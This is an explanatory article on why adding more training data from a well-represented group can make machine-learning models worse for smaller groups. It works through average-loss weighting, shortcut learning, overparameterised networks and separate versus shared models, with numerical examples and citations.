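# How more training data from a well-represented group can worsen a model's bias against smaller groups

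## What does it mean for extra data to amplify bias?

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from examples, which usually come from several groups, such as customers in different regions, patients of different ethnicities, or speakers of different languages. Often, one group supplies most of the examples. Adding more from that group can make the model less accurate for the smaller groups, or widen the gap in accuracy between them and the largest group. Researchers then say that the extra data amplifies the model's bias.

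*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) describes a system that works out how much data to collect from each group. The paper gives the example of a company that sells apps online. The company divides its purchase records by region and has far more from America than from anywhere else. It wants its app recommendations to be accurate overall and about equally accurate in every region. Tae and Whang argue that buying more American records would help the company little and may make its recommendations in other regions worse.

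The example is hypothetical, and Tae and Whang vary in how firmly they put it. In their abstract, they write that more American data "will only bias the model training", but in their introduction they write that it "may" bias the data and influence accuracy elsewhere. In *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning*, Whang, Tae and colleagues (2021) describe a possible negative effect on the other regions. Since the other regions' records are unchanged, any effect on those regions depends on how developers train models.

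### How training averages over groups

The company's purchase records form its training set, the examples from which the model learns. Each example pairs facts about a customer (the features) with the outcome the model should predict (the label), here whether the customer installed a certain app. A group is a subset of examples that share a feature, such as region; Tae and Whang call it a slice. The majority group has many training examples (n_maj) and the minority group has few (n_min). These terms refer to counts in the training data, so customers in Asia may outnumber customers in America and still be a minority in this company's records.

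Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. One common version, the logistic loss, equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. Suppose a customer installs an app. If the model had assigned that a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it had assigned only 0.2, the loss is about 1.61.

A model can have a very low loss on its training examples simply because it has memorised them, so developers hold some examples back. They usually build models on the training data, choose among them using validation data, and report the final score on test data not used in either step (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*). A group's loss is the model's average loss on held-out examples from that group. Tae and Whang, for instance, held back 500 examples per group to measure it.

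The standard way to train is to pick the model with the lowest mean loss over all the training examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation; "average-loss training" is plainer. The procedure makes no mention of groups, but one can always split the mean by group:

average loss = (n_maj / n) × L_maj + (n_min / n) × L_min

Here n is the total number of examples, and L_maj and L_min are the mean losses on the majority and minority groups' training examples. Each group counts in proportion to its share of the training set, which *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) calls its allocation.

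Suppose the company has 900 American records and 100 from elsewhere, so the weights are 0.90 and 0.10. If it buys 1,000 more American records, the counts become 1,900 and 100, and the weights become 0.95 and 0.05. The minority's weight halves, although it still has 100 records. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest, rises from 9 to 19.

That shift can change which model has the lowest average loss. Suppose a variant of the current model has a loss 0.01 lower for Americans and 0.15 higher for everyone else. With the original records, the variant's average loss is 0.006 higher than the current model's (0.90 × −0.01 + 0.10 × 0.15), so the current model stays. After the purchase, the variant's average loss is 0.002 lower, so it replaces the current model. This can happen only when the two groups are best served by different models. If one available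 model is best for both, it has the lowest average loss whatever each group's share of the data.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same split. It notes that under strong imbalance the minority's term may become negligible, so minimising the whole sum is nearly the same as minimising the majority's part alone. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the typical result "representation disparity", meaning a low average loss with a high loss for some small group.

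The weights in training may not match the population the model will serve. Rolf and colleagues write the model's overall loss in use as a similar weighted average, but weight each group by its share of that population. If a company has half of its customers but only 5% of its records outside America, the loss for those customers has a weight of 5% in training and 50% in use.

### Three outcomes that share a name

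In this invented example, the majority's loss is 0.30 and the minority's is 0.50 before the purchase. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) measures discrimination by the absolute difference between two such figures. This gap is 0.20 here. People might call any of the outcomes below "amplified bias".

| | Majority loss | Minority loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
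| Harm | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Widening | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Forgone gain: money spent on majority data | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Forgone gain: same money spent on minority data | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The app-store example suggests harm. The minority's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and customers outside America get worse recommendations than before. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found a case of harm in intensive-care records. They trained models on 1,000 examples from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, extra data from any source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. The added records came from patients of all groups, so this is harm from extra data in general, and only loosely a case of one group's data crowding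 out another's.

With widening, the minority's loss stays at 0.50 while the majority's falls to 0.22, so the model performs no worse for either group. The gap is the same size as under harm, so readers of a study that reports only the gap cannot tell which occurred. Whether widening is objectionable depends on what the model is for. A company may accept it in app recommendations, but where people compete for the same loans or jobs, being served relatively worse could itself be a disadvantage.

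A forgone gain is visible only when compared with a purchase the company did not make. The minority's loss falls slightly, to 0.49, but it would have fallen to 0.38 if the company had spent the same money on minority records. The comparison depends on what records cost as well as on how much the model learns from them. When Tae and Whang paid online workers to find photographs of faces, finding an image of an Indian woman took 104.6 seconds on average and finding one of a Black man took 67.6, so a fixed sum does not buy the same number of images from every group.

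Several papers use "amplification" to mean something other than the effect of adding majority data. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare the gap under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. If separate models give a gap of 0.10 and the shared model gives 0.30, the ratio is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification, even though no data has been added. Hashimoto and colleagues use "disparity amplification" for a loop in which badly served users leave, supply less data, and are served even worse by the next model. Bachoc and colleagues use the term for an effect during training, when models fit the majority first and learn the minority's features only later. Applying a result under one of these definitions to the effect of adding majority data requires further argument.

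### On top of the minority's data, or in place of it

The company can raise the majority's share of a training set in two ways. It can add American records and leave the records from elsewhere unchanged, or it can keep the total fixed and replace some of the records from elsewhere with American ones. Suppose it again starts with 900 American records and 100 from elsewhere. Adding 1,000 American records gives 1,900 and 100, while replacing 50 of the others gives 950 and 50. Both sets are 95% American and have an imbalance ratio of 19, but replacement removes half of the minority's examples.

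People often confuse studies that add majority data with studies that replace minority data with majority data, since both end with a more lopsided dataset. If accuracy for the minority drops after a replacement, the cause may be the extra majority data, the missing minority data, or both. Such a result is direct evidence about how to divide a fixed budget, and therefore about the gains the minority misses when more of that budget goes to majority data. It is much weaker evidence that extra majority data does harm when no minority data is removed.

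Much of the best-known work uses replacement, where the total number of examples stays fixed and one group's share grows at the other's expense. In simulations for *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) fixed the total at 3,000 examples and varied the majority's share. Raising that share from 50% to 90% cuts the minority from 1,500 examples to 300. Rolf and colleagues likewise study training sets of a fixed size. For *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built eleven datasets of equal size for each pair of groups, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

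In a test on photographs of faces from eight groups defined by race and gender, Tae and Whang added images of White men only and left the other seven groups at 300 images each. Loss rose for most of the other groups and fell for White women, whose images resemble the added ones.

The measured effect of extra data can depend on a study's design. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They sorted the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and tracked accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. It fell in 43% of cases when they added the second hospital's images, and in 51% when they cut the merged set back to the size of the original set. Part of the benefit of the second hospital's data therefore came from simply having more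 images.

### Measuring the difference

Equal error rates is the fairness standard closest to the app company's aim. A model meets it if it makes mistakes equally often in every group. For two groups, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, write it as

P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1)

where ŷ is the prediction, y the true label and z the group. They keep this apart from equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates, with good reason. Imagine two groups of 100 loan applicants, each with 50 who would repay. The model wrongly turns down ten good applicants in one group and wrongly approves ten bad ones in the other. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but all the wrongful refusals fall on one of them.

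Worst-group error is the highest error rate among the groups. Sagawa and colleagues use it because the average error rate can be low even when a small group's is high. If 95% of test examples come from a group with a 4% error rate and 5% come from a group with a 30% error rate, the overall error rate is only 5.3%.

Tae and Whang extend equal error rates to any number of groups and use loss instead of counting mistakes. Their unfairness score is the average absolute difference between each group's loss and the loss on the whole dataset:

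unfairness = average over groups of | group loss − overall loss |

In their example, two groups of equal size have losses of 5 and 3, so the overall loss is 4 and the score is 1. The developers then collect more data for the first group only, and its loss falls to 2. That group is now larger, so the overall loss is 2.4, and the score is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.5.

With two groups, the score is always half the gap between their losses, but with three or more it also depends on the groups' sizes. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. If they are equally large, the overall loss is 0.4 and the score is about 0.13. If the first group makes up 90% of the data and the others 5% each, the overall loss falls to 0.23 and the score rises to 0.19, even though no group's loss has changed.

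Reporting the worst-served group's result alongside any measure of disparity helps show whether a group was harmed or the gap grew only because other groups improved. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) gives both for one hospital, where adding data from three other hospitals raised the disparity between groups from 0.198 to 0.448 and cut worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. Every group had an accuracy of at least 0.750 before the addition, so any group at 0.500 afterwards was harmed, though small samples probably account for much of the change.

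### Gaps that have little to do with group size

Unequal group sizes in the training data are one of several sources of bias. Suresh and Guttag give the example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and she reduces the problem by collecting many more images of women. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates, but collecting more examples of women doesn't help. His labels are human assessors' ratings, used as a proxy for actual ability, and the new examples are labeled with the same kind of faulty ratings.

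Faulty labels can also distort measurements of bias. In its income-prediction experiments, *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) found that as data was added, the gap between men and women shrank when measured with the recorded labels but grew when measured with more trustworthy ones.

Uninformative features are another cause. Chen and colleagues split each group's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. Variance is error that comes from which training examples happened to be drawn, and it tends to shrink as a group's sample grows. Bias, in this narrower statistical sense, is error from using a type of model that fits the group poorly. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the features do not fully determine the answer. If the app company has browsing histories for Americans and only a country code for everyone else, it needs new variables for the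 other customers, because more rows of country codes will not help.

The same distinction may explain why more data has closed some gaps and not others. *Retiring Adult* (2021) recounts that IBM reported a tenfold drop in error for darker-skinned women after retraining its face-recognition system on more diverse photographs. In the paper's own tests on census-type tables, larger datasets did not automatically reduce disparities. A clear photograph usually contains enough information to get the answer right for anyone, whereas a person's age, job and schooling do not determine their income. Even with photographs, equal numbers do not guarantee equal results. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a model trained on a balanced dataset to guess age from faces still performed worse for some racial groups than others.

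## How can extra majority data make a shared model worse for a minority?

The effect appears even in a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the app company uses a single number to predict the star rating any customer will give an app. Americans' true average rating is d stars higher than other customers', and ratings within each group have variance s². With squared-error loss, average-loss training sets this number to the plain average of all N ratings in the training set, where N = n_maj + n_min.

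Over many possible samples, that number lies on average a fraction n_maj/N of the way from the minority's true average to the majority's. It also varies from sample to sample, with variance s²/N. The minority's excess risk is its expected squared error beyond the s² that no single number could remove, and it has two parts:

excess risk = (n_maj/N)² d² + s²/N

The first part is the pull towards the majority, which grows with the majority's share of the data. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks with every extra example, whichever group it comes from. So more American ratings help other customers by reducing the noise but hurt them by strengthening the pull. With s = 1 and 100 minority ratings, the minority's excess risk is as follows.

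| True difference d | n_maj = 100 | n_maj = 250 | n_maj = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.0041 | 0.0030 |
| about 0.084 (d² = 0.007) | 0.0068 | 0.0064 | 0.0067 |
| 0.5 | 0.0675 | 0.1304 | 0.2035 |

If the company averaged only the 100 minority ratings, the minority's excess risk would be s²/n_min, or 0.01. When the groups differ by half a star, the shared model's excess risk for the minority is nearly seven times as high with 100 American ratings and twenty times as high with 900. The same increase in American ratings reduces the Americans' excess risk from 0.0675 to 0.0035. When the groups differ by only a twentieth of a star, going from 100 to 900 American ratings nearly halves the minority's excess risk, and the shared model is better for the minority than a separate one throughout that range.

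### How large a difference is too large?

As n_maj grows, the pull increases at a rate of 2·n_maj·n_min·d²/N³ and the noise decreases at a rate of s²/N². Setting one against the other, one more majority example hurts the minority when

d² > (s²/2) × (1/n_maj + 1/n_min)

(This treats the counts as continuous, which matters only when there are very few examples.) In the middle row of the table, the two sides are equal at n_maj = 250, so the minority's risk falls until that point and then rises.

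The right-hand side shrinks as the majority grows, but never below s²/(2·n_min), which is 0.005 here. So no number of American ratings will do harm if the groups differ by less than about 0.07 stars. With a larger difference, adding American ratings eventually makes the model worse for the minority, and each further addition increases the harm.

Another majority example can make the shared model worse for the minority even while that model still serves the minority better than one fitted to the minority alone. The shared model becomes the worse of the two when d² > s² × (1/n_maj + 1/n_min), which is twice the first threshold. In the middle row, the minority's risk rises towards 0.007 as the company buys more American ratings, but it stays below the minority-only model's 0.01. The right-hand side of the inequality is the squared standard error of the measured difference between the two groups'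 averages, so sharing a model helps the minority as long as the true difference is smaller than that standard error.

In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derive a more general version of this formula for organisations, such as hospitals, that combine their estimates without sharing patients' records. In one of their examples, three participants with 5 samples each have an expected error of 2 if they work alone and 1.3 if they pool. When one of them grows to 25 samples, the pooled error of the other two rises to 1.55. This is still better than working alone, but slightly worse than the 1.5 they would get by pooling only with each other. If all three have 25 samples, each has an error of 0.4 alone and 0.8 in the pool. A group with plenty of data has little noise left to remove, so it gains less from other groups' data and starts to be harmed by it sooner.

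Donahue and Kleinberg obtain the same two terms, noise and pull toward the majority, for linear regression, where the model fits a coefficient for each input. The noise is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients. If the groups differ in only a few coefficients, a model with more coefficients has more noise for extra data to remove, but the pull is no stronger. The minority is therefore harmed only at a larger amount of majority data.

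Error can also fall and then rise in classification. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) hold a set of "target" examples fixed, representing the minority, and add examples from a different source. Their simplest classifier sorts numbers into two classes using a cut-off midway between the classes' averages. The second source is a copy of the first with every value shifted by the same amount. As shifted examples are added, the target's error keeps falling if the shift is small, but falls and then rises if the shift is larger. With 100 target examples and a shift of 1.6, error was lowest with 28 shifted examples. When they split the cut-off's error into variance and squared bias, the variance fell and the squared bias rose, just as the noise and the pull do in the ratings example.

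The pattern also appeared in neural networks. When the target was upright photographs of birds and cats, adding slightly rotated ones lowered the error. At rotations of 60 and 135 degrees, a network trained on twenty rotated images for every upright one did worse than a network trained on fewer rotated images. In other tests, the initial dip in error appeared when target examples were scarce. With many target examples, the dip shrank or vanished, and the error could rise from the start.

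### From an average to a boundary

Adding examples from one group can change a classifier's predictions for another, even though a classifier does not usually output an average. Tae and Whang illustrate this with a drawing of three groups: circles, triangles and squares. Each shape is black or white to show its label, and the model is a straight line meant to separate black shapes on its left from white ones on its right. When they enlarge all three groups by half, the line hardly moves. When they add only white triangles, the line shifts left, putting more of them on its right. The model now classifies all the white squares correctly, but it also now misclassifies some black circles.

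Whang and colleagues draw a smaller version in which two extra triangles are enough to shift the line, as the imbalance ratio goes from 1 to 2. Both drawings are illustrations, not experiments, but invented numbers show why the line should move. Suppose the shapes overlap in a narrow strip near the line, which holds 30 black circles, 20 white triangles and 5 white squares. Calling everything in the strip black produces 25 errors and calling it white produces 30, so the model calls it black. If we add 20 white triangles, calling the strip black would produce 45 errors and calling it white would still produce 30, so the line moves to the other side of the strip. The model now gets all 30 circles wrong and all 5 squares right. If every group had doubled instead, the totals would have been 50 and 60, and the line would not have moved.

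The squares show that a small group can gain from extra data on another group if the two groups' labels agree, as White women did in Tae and Whang's test on faces. The effect on a small group depends on which group grows as well as how lopsided the data becomes.

When both groups grow at the same rate, the line stays where it is, but that can be a bad place for some groups. In the ratings example, suppose d = 0.5 and both groups grow from 100 ratings to 500. The minority's excess risk falls only from 0.0675 to 0.0635, because the noise shrinks while the pull stays at 0.0625. That is far lower than the 0.2035 from splitting the same 1,000 ratings 900 to 100, but still about six times the risk of a model fitted only to the original 100 minority ratings.

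Tae and Whang describe a model in this position as overfitting to the larger group. The term can mislead, because overfitting usually means learning the random noise in a particular sample, and the standard fix is a larger sample. Here, the model would still be pulled towards the majority even with unlimited data in the same group proportions.

### When the groups are in conflict

Extra majority data can do this kind of harm only if the groups need different answers for similar inputs and the model cannot, or in practice does not, give both.

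Suppose 60% of Americans with a certain browsing history install an app, compared with 20% of other customers with the same history. If the model has no information about where customers live, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the overall install rate among customers with that history. With 50 customers from each group, that rate is 40%. With 450 Americans and 50 others, it rises to 56%, which is further from the other customers' rate of 20%. If no American had that browsing history, American records would have no direct influence on the prediction, and a sufficiently flexible model could predict the other customers' rate correctly.

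*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares a group-blind classifier, which does not receive the group as an input, with split classifiers, which developers train and use separately for each group. It measures how much splitting reduces the loss of the worst-served group. When the groups have similar inputs but different correct answers, every group-blind classifier must do badly on at least one of them, and neither more data nor a more flexible model can fix this. When the correct answers are similar, splitting gains little.

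If the groups differ in both their inputs and their answers, the outcome depends on the model. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one group's inputs cluster around a low value and the other's around a high one. The right answer is "yes" for members of the low group above their cluster's centre and for members of the high group below theirs. A model with a single cut-off does no better than chance for one of the groups. A model that can answer "yes" between two cut-offs is almost perfect for both if the clusters are far apart.

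Wang and colleagues then looked for these patterns in 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define the groups. Among datasets where both inputs and answers differed between groups, splitting always brought a noticeable gain for logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary. For decision trees, which can draw more complicated boundaries, the gain was small on some of those datasets. Each group had at least 8,000 examples, so these results concern what the models could express and provide little evidence about small samples.

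A shift in the inputs alone need not cause conflict. De Silva and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in one collection of small photographs, using extra images from a second collection that looked different but had labels, such as "frog", with the same meaning. Adding these images steadily lowered the network's error on the first collection, although more slowly than adding images from the first would have.

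A model may also fail to serve both groups even when it could. De Silva and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from cats using 100 photographs of them, then mixed in photographs of ships and trucks under the same two labels. Ships don't look much like cats, so a network could in principle learn both tasks. But error on birds and cats rose as they added more ships and trucks. Pre-training the network on other photographs of birds and cats lowered the error overall but did not stop the rise, and neither did tuning the training settings on bird and cat images. The average-loss argument explains this result less well, particularly for large models that fit all their training data.

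### Telling the model which group it is looking at

When a model has to make the same prediction for two groups, an obvious remedy is to include group membership as an input. This fully solves the problem in the ratings example, because the model can then learn one average for Americans and another for everyone else.

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes two groups for which one feature predicts the answer perfectly but in opposite directions. A high value means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores the group gets every majority case right and every minority case wrong. Adding the group as an input does not fix this. A linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so the group can shift a person's score by a constant but cannot reverse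 the effect of the other feature. No linear classifier can beat 50% accuracy in both groups at once. A decision tree can split on the group first, but if developers cap its size, each group gets only part of the tree.

Dwork and colleagues also trained a classifier to find photographs of people in suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits and only 44 of women in suits. It ranked a woman in a tuxedo among the women most likely to be wearing a suit. Adding each person's gender as an input did not change its top ten women, but training a separate classifier for each gender replaced two of them. The shared and separate classifiers were both 94.5% accurate, and the researchers present the case only as an anecdote.

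Even where telling the model the group works, it adds estimation error for the minority. Rolf and colleagues analyse a linear model whose coefficients are the same for both groups but whose baseline differs. Data from both groups helps to estimate the coefficients, but only minority data can be used to estimate the minority's baseline, and estimating it adds s²/n_min to the minority's risk. With 100 minority examples and s = 1, that is 0.01 again, however much majority data there is. If the baselines differ by only 0.05, ignoring the difference adds less to the risk than estimating it. In their experiments, losses for groups with a small share of the training data could deteriorate more sharply when the model received the group as an input. They think this was probably because the model had too few examples to learn what was specific to each group.

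### Separate models, and something in between

Training a separate model for each group removes the pull, but each model must then learn everything from its own group's data. Wang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, splitting never makes any group worse off. With limited data, their bounds include an error term that grows roughly with √(D/n_min), where D measures how flexible the model is. A flexible model trained only on a small group's data may overfit in the ordinary sense.

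In the ratings example, with 900 American ratings, switching from a shared model to a separate one cuts the minority's risk from 0.2035 to 0.01 if the groups differ by half a star. If they differ by a twentieth of a star, switching raises the risk from 0.0030 to 0.01.

Developers can also choose a compromise between a shared model and separate ones. Dwork and colleagues train a model for each group on everyone's data, but give examples from other groups a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives a fully separate model, and a weight of 1 gives a shared one. In their analysis, the best weight is 0 once a group has enough data of its own, and between 0 and 1 before that. They tested this on more than 40 datasets, using an arbitrary feature to define the groups. Including the other group's data at a reduced weight improved on fully separate models in a number of cases. Fully separate models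 did clearly worse on several datasets than a single model that received the group as an input.

In the ratings example with 900 American ratings, the best mixture of the two groups' averages lowers the minority's risk to 0.0027, 0.0045 and 0.0096 for the three differences in the table. In all three cases, the risk is lower than with either the shared model or the separate one. If the company resets the weight after each purchase, more American data can no longer hurt, because the company can always give that data less weight.

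With several groups, the effect of adding a large one depends on what each group mixes its own estimate with. Donahue and Kleinberg consider three participants with 30 samples each and one with 300, where each blends its own estimate with the average of the whole pool. The small participants have an error of 0.278 if they pool only with each other and 0.280 if the large one joins, because the large one dominates the pooled average. If each participant can choose a separate weight for every other participant, adding the large one lowers the small participants' error to 0.269.

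All of this assumes that someone knows which group each example belongs to and is allowed to use that information. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid using different classifiers for people in different protected groups, for instance in hiring. Choosing a good weight also requires knowing how much the groups differ. De Silva and colleagues removed the late rise in error by tuning the weight, but they needed extra examples from the target group to do so, and these may be scarce for a small minority.

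## Why can large models that fit all their training data show the same effect?

Averaging over groups matters when a model must trade errors in one group against errors in another. A large neural network often doesn't have to, because it can fit every training example, including the minority's. Both groups' training losses then fall to nearly zero, so weighting them by 0.95 and 0.05 makes little difference. Such networks can still perform badly on new examples from a small group, and extra majority data can make that performance worse.

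A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it needs to fit its data. Many settings of those parameters then give zero training error but different predictions for new examples. A training procedure tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, which is called its inductive bias, and group sizes can influence which one it reaches. Researchers have traced this influence to shortcuts in the majority's data and to the most extreme training examples. Another explanation is that developers often stop training before the model has learned what is specific to the minority.

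### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues studied two image collections in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model must say whether a person's hair is blond, and far more of the blond people are women than men. In Waterbirds, it must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against the matching background. Each combination of answer and irrelevant feature counts as a group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives the number of Waterbirds training images in each:

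| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that uses only the background correctly classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images. To reach zero training error, it must memorise the other 240 by fitting incidental details that don't help it classify any other image. A model that uses only the bird must also memorise some images, because some birds are hard to recognise. If it would otherwise get 10% of the images wrong, it must memorise about 480.

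Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution needs less memorising, which here is to rely on the background. The resulting model correctly labels all 56 waterbirds on land in the training data, but it is likely to label a new waterbird on land as a landbird.

Suppose the developers double the number of images in the two large groups. The background model still has 240 exceptions to memorise, while the bird model has about 935. The shortcut's advantage has grown even though the minority images haven't changed. If the developers instead cut every group to 56 images, the background model must memorise 112 and the bird model about 22.

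Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Each example has one informative feature, one shortcut feature and a great many noise features, which allow the model to correct its answer on one training example without changing the others. Among all the linear models that fit the data, training converges on the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For some constants a, b and c,

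sum for a model that uses the shortcut ≤ a + b × n_min

sum for any model that ignores the shortcut ≥ c × (n_maj + n_min)

Adding majority examples raises only the second line. The theorem assumes extreme conditions, including a majority at least 2,000 times the size of the minority and a shortcut with almost no noise. A large enough model then gets at least two-thirds of the worst group's test examples wrong.

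Their simulations used milder conditions. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority's share was high and the shortcut was at least about as clear a signal as the informative features. Larger models did better when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. These simulations replaced minority examples with majority ones, so they don't isolate the effect of adding majority data.

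Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, similarly found that the clarity of the shortcut matters. Models made certain predictions for a group more often than the training data would suggest, mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the right answer.

### What happened when researchers removed the surplus

The experiments on photographs come closer to testing the effect of extra data. Sagawa and colleagues first trained on all of CelebA, counting small groups more heavily so that every group had equal weight. Their smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to reach zero training error had a lower average test error, but a worst-group error above 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fit all the training data. The models with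 no training error had their highest test error on the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

The researchers then subsampled CelebA, discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest one, which left 3.4% of the dataset. A large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, slightly lower than the average error of the small network trained on the full dataset.

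Since subsampling keeps every example from the smallest group, the comparison shows that the 96.6% of the data it removed had been harming that group in large networks. Removing this data is not quite the reverse of adding data from one group, because subsampling trims every group except the smallest, including other small ones. In Waterbirds, it removes 128 of the 184 landbirds on water.

The results also show why equal weights were not enough. In the linear version, once a model can separate all the training examples, training converges on the same solution whatever weight each example has. Even an example with a tiny weight must end up on the correct side of the boundary, whereas discarding the example removes that requirement.

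*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same failure in standard training. When the link between shortcut and answer was strong, uncorrected models were almost perfect on the majority groups and almost always wrong on the worst minority group. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flags training images that a fully trained model classifies fragilely, meaning that a perturbation can change the result. It flagged about 70% of the images in each Waterbirds minority group, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the majority groups, as one would expect if the model had memorised most of the minority images.

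Extra majority data can help remove shortcuts that exist only by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a rare class with n examples and a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the class. The probability that all n examples share the same value is 2^(1−n), or one in 16 for five examples. A model could mistake such a coincidence for a rule. More examples of the common class make that mistake less likely, because many of them will have that value too. The benefit shrinks quickly as the imbalance grows, and severe imbalance biases what the model learns towards the common class.

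### When there is no shortcut

A model that fits every example can also blend two groups that simply follow different rules. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyse a two-layer network whose first layer stays at random values while training adjusts only the second. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so the model cannot tell them apart, but the coefficients that link inputs to outcomes differ. As the data and the model grow in proportion, the minority's expected squared error includes the term

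D² × [A × (n_maj/N)² + V × (n_maj/N) × (n_min/N)]

where D² is the squared difference between the groups' coefficients and N is again the total number of examples. A and V depend on how many inputs, parameters and examples there are. The first part has the same form as the pull towards the majority in the star-rating example. Fitting the minority's training examples exactly does not remove it, because the majority's examples still shape the predictions for new minority cases.

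Subsampling reduces this pull but also discards data that could help the model learn what the groups have in common. Maity and colleagues calculate that when the majority makes up 80% of the data, subsampling lowers the minority's error substantially if the two relationships are very different, and most of all if they are opposite. If they are nearly the same, subsampling makes little difference, and for the larger models it is slightly worse than keeping all the data.

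Their results on model size differ from those of Sagawa and colleagues. In this regression problem, making an overparameterised model larger never harmed the minority. In a classification version they simulated, larger models helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficients was less than 90 degrees and hurt it when the angle was greater. Size alone therefore cannot explain the high error rates on CelebA, because the outcome also depends on how the groups' data differ.

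Subramonian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with exact formulas for a linear model that mimics a simplified neural network. A shared model can have a wider gap between groups than separate models even when the groups are equal in size, so imbalance is not always the cause. In one set of tests, sharing a model generally widened the gap when the model had more parameters than training examples and narrowed it when it had fewer. Both effects were weak early in training and grew later.

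Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits coloured red or green in equal numbers, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green. The gap between the colours was much smaller with a shared network than with separate ones, because the cleaner red examples helped the shared network read green digits. They compare this with the "positive transfer" that Mannelli and colleagues (2024) describe in a related exact theory, where imbalanced groups benefit from a shared model if their rules are similar enough.

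### The outermost examples

Sagawa and colleagues focus on how many exceptions a model must memorise. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, look instead at which examples determine the boundary. When a straight boundary can perfectly separate the two classes in the training data, training on the logistic loss gradually converges on the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples at the edge of that gap affect the boundary's position.

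Suppose a model uses a single feature, with the majority class centred to the left of zero and the minority class equally far to the right, both with the same spread. Zero is the fairest cut-off, but the maximum-margin cut-off lies halfway between the rightmost majority example and the leftmost minority example. A larger sample from a normal distribution usually contains more extreme values, so the majority's rightmost example lies further from its centre than the minority's leftmost example does from its own. This moves the cut-off towards the minority.

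Let U(t) be the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/t, measured from the centre of its class. The most extreme of t draws is typically close to U(t). With p majority and m minority examples, the cut-off shifts by about

½ × [U(p) − U(m)]

For a normal distribution, U(100) is 2.33 standard deviations and U(10,000) is 3.72. In the table, the minority always has 100 examples, and each class's centre is 3.72 standard deviations from zero.

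| Majority examples | Typical reach of the majority, U(p) | Shift towards the minority | Minority errors per 10,000 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.70 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1.21 | 61 |

The minority's data is the same in every row, and the model makes no training errors in any of them, so the extra majority examples alone raise the minority's error rate. The effect grows slowly, though. Going from 10,000 to a million majority examples adds only about half a standard deviation to the shift. Error rates also remain low, because the classes must be far apart for a boundary to separate them perfectly. This setting therefore does not by itself account for a worst-group error above 60%.

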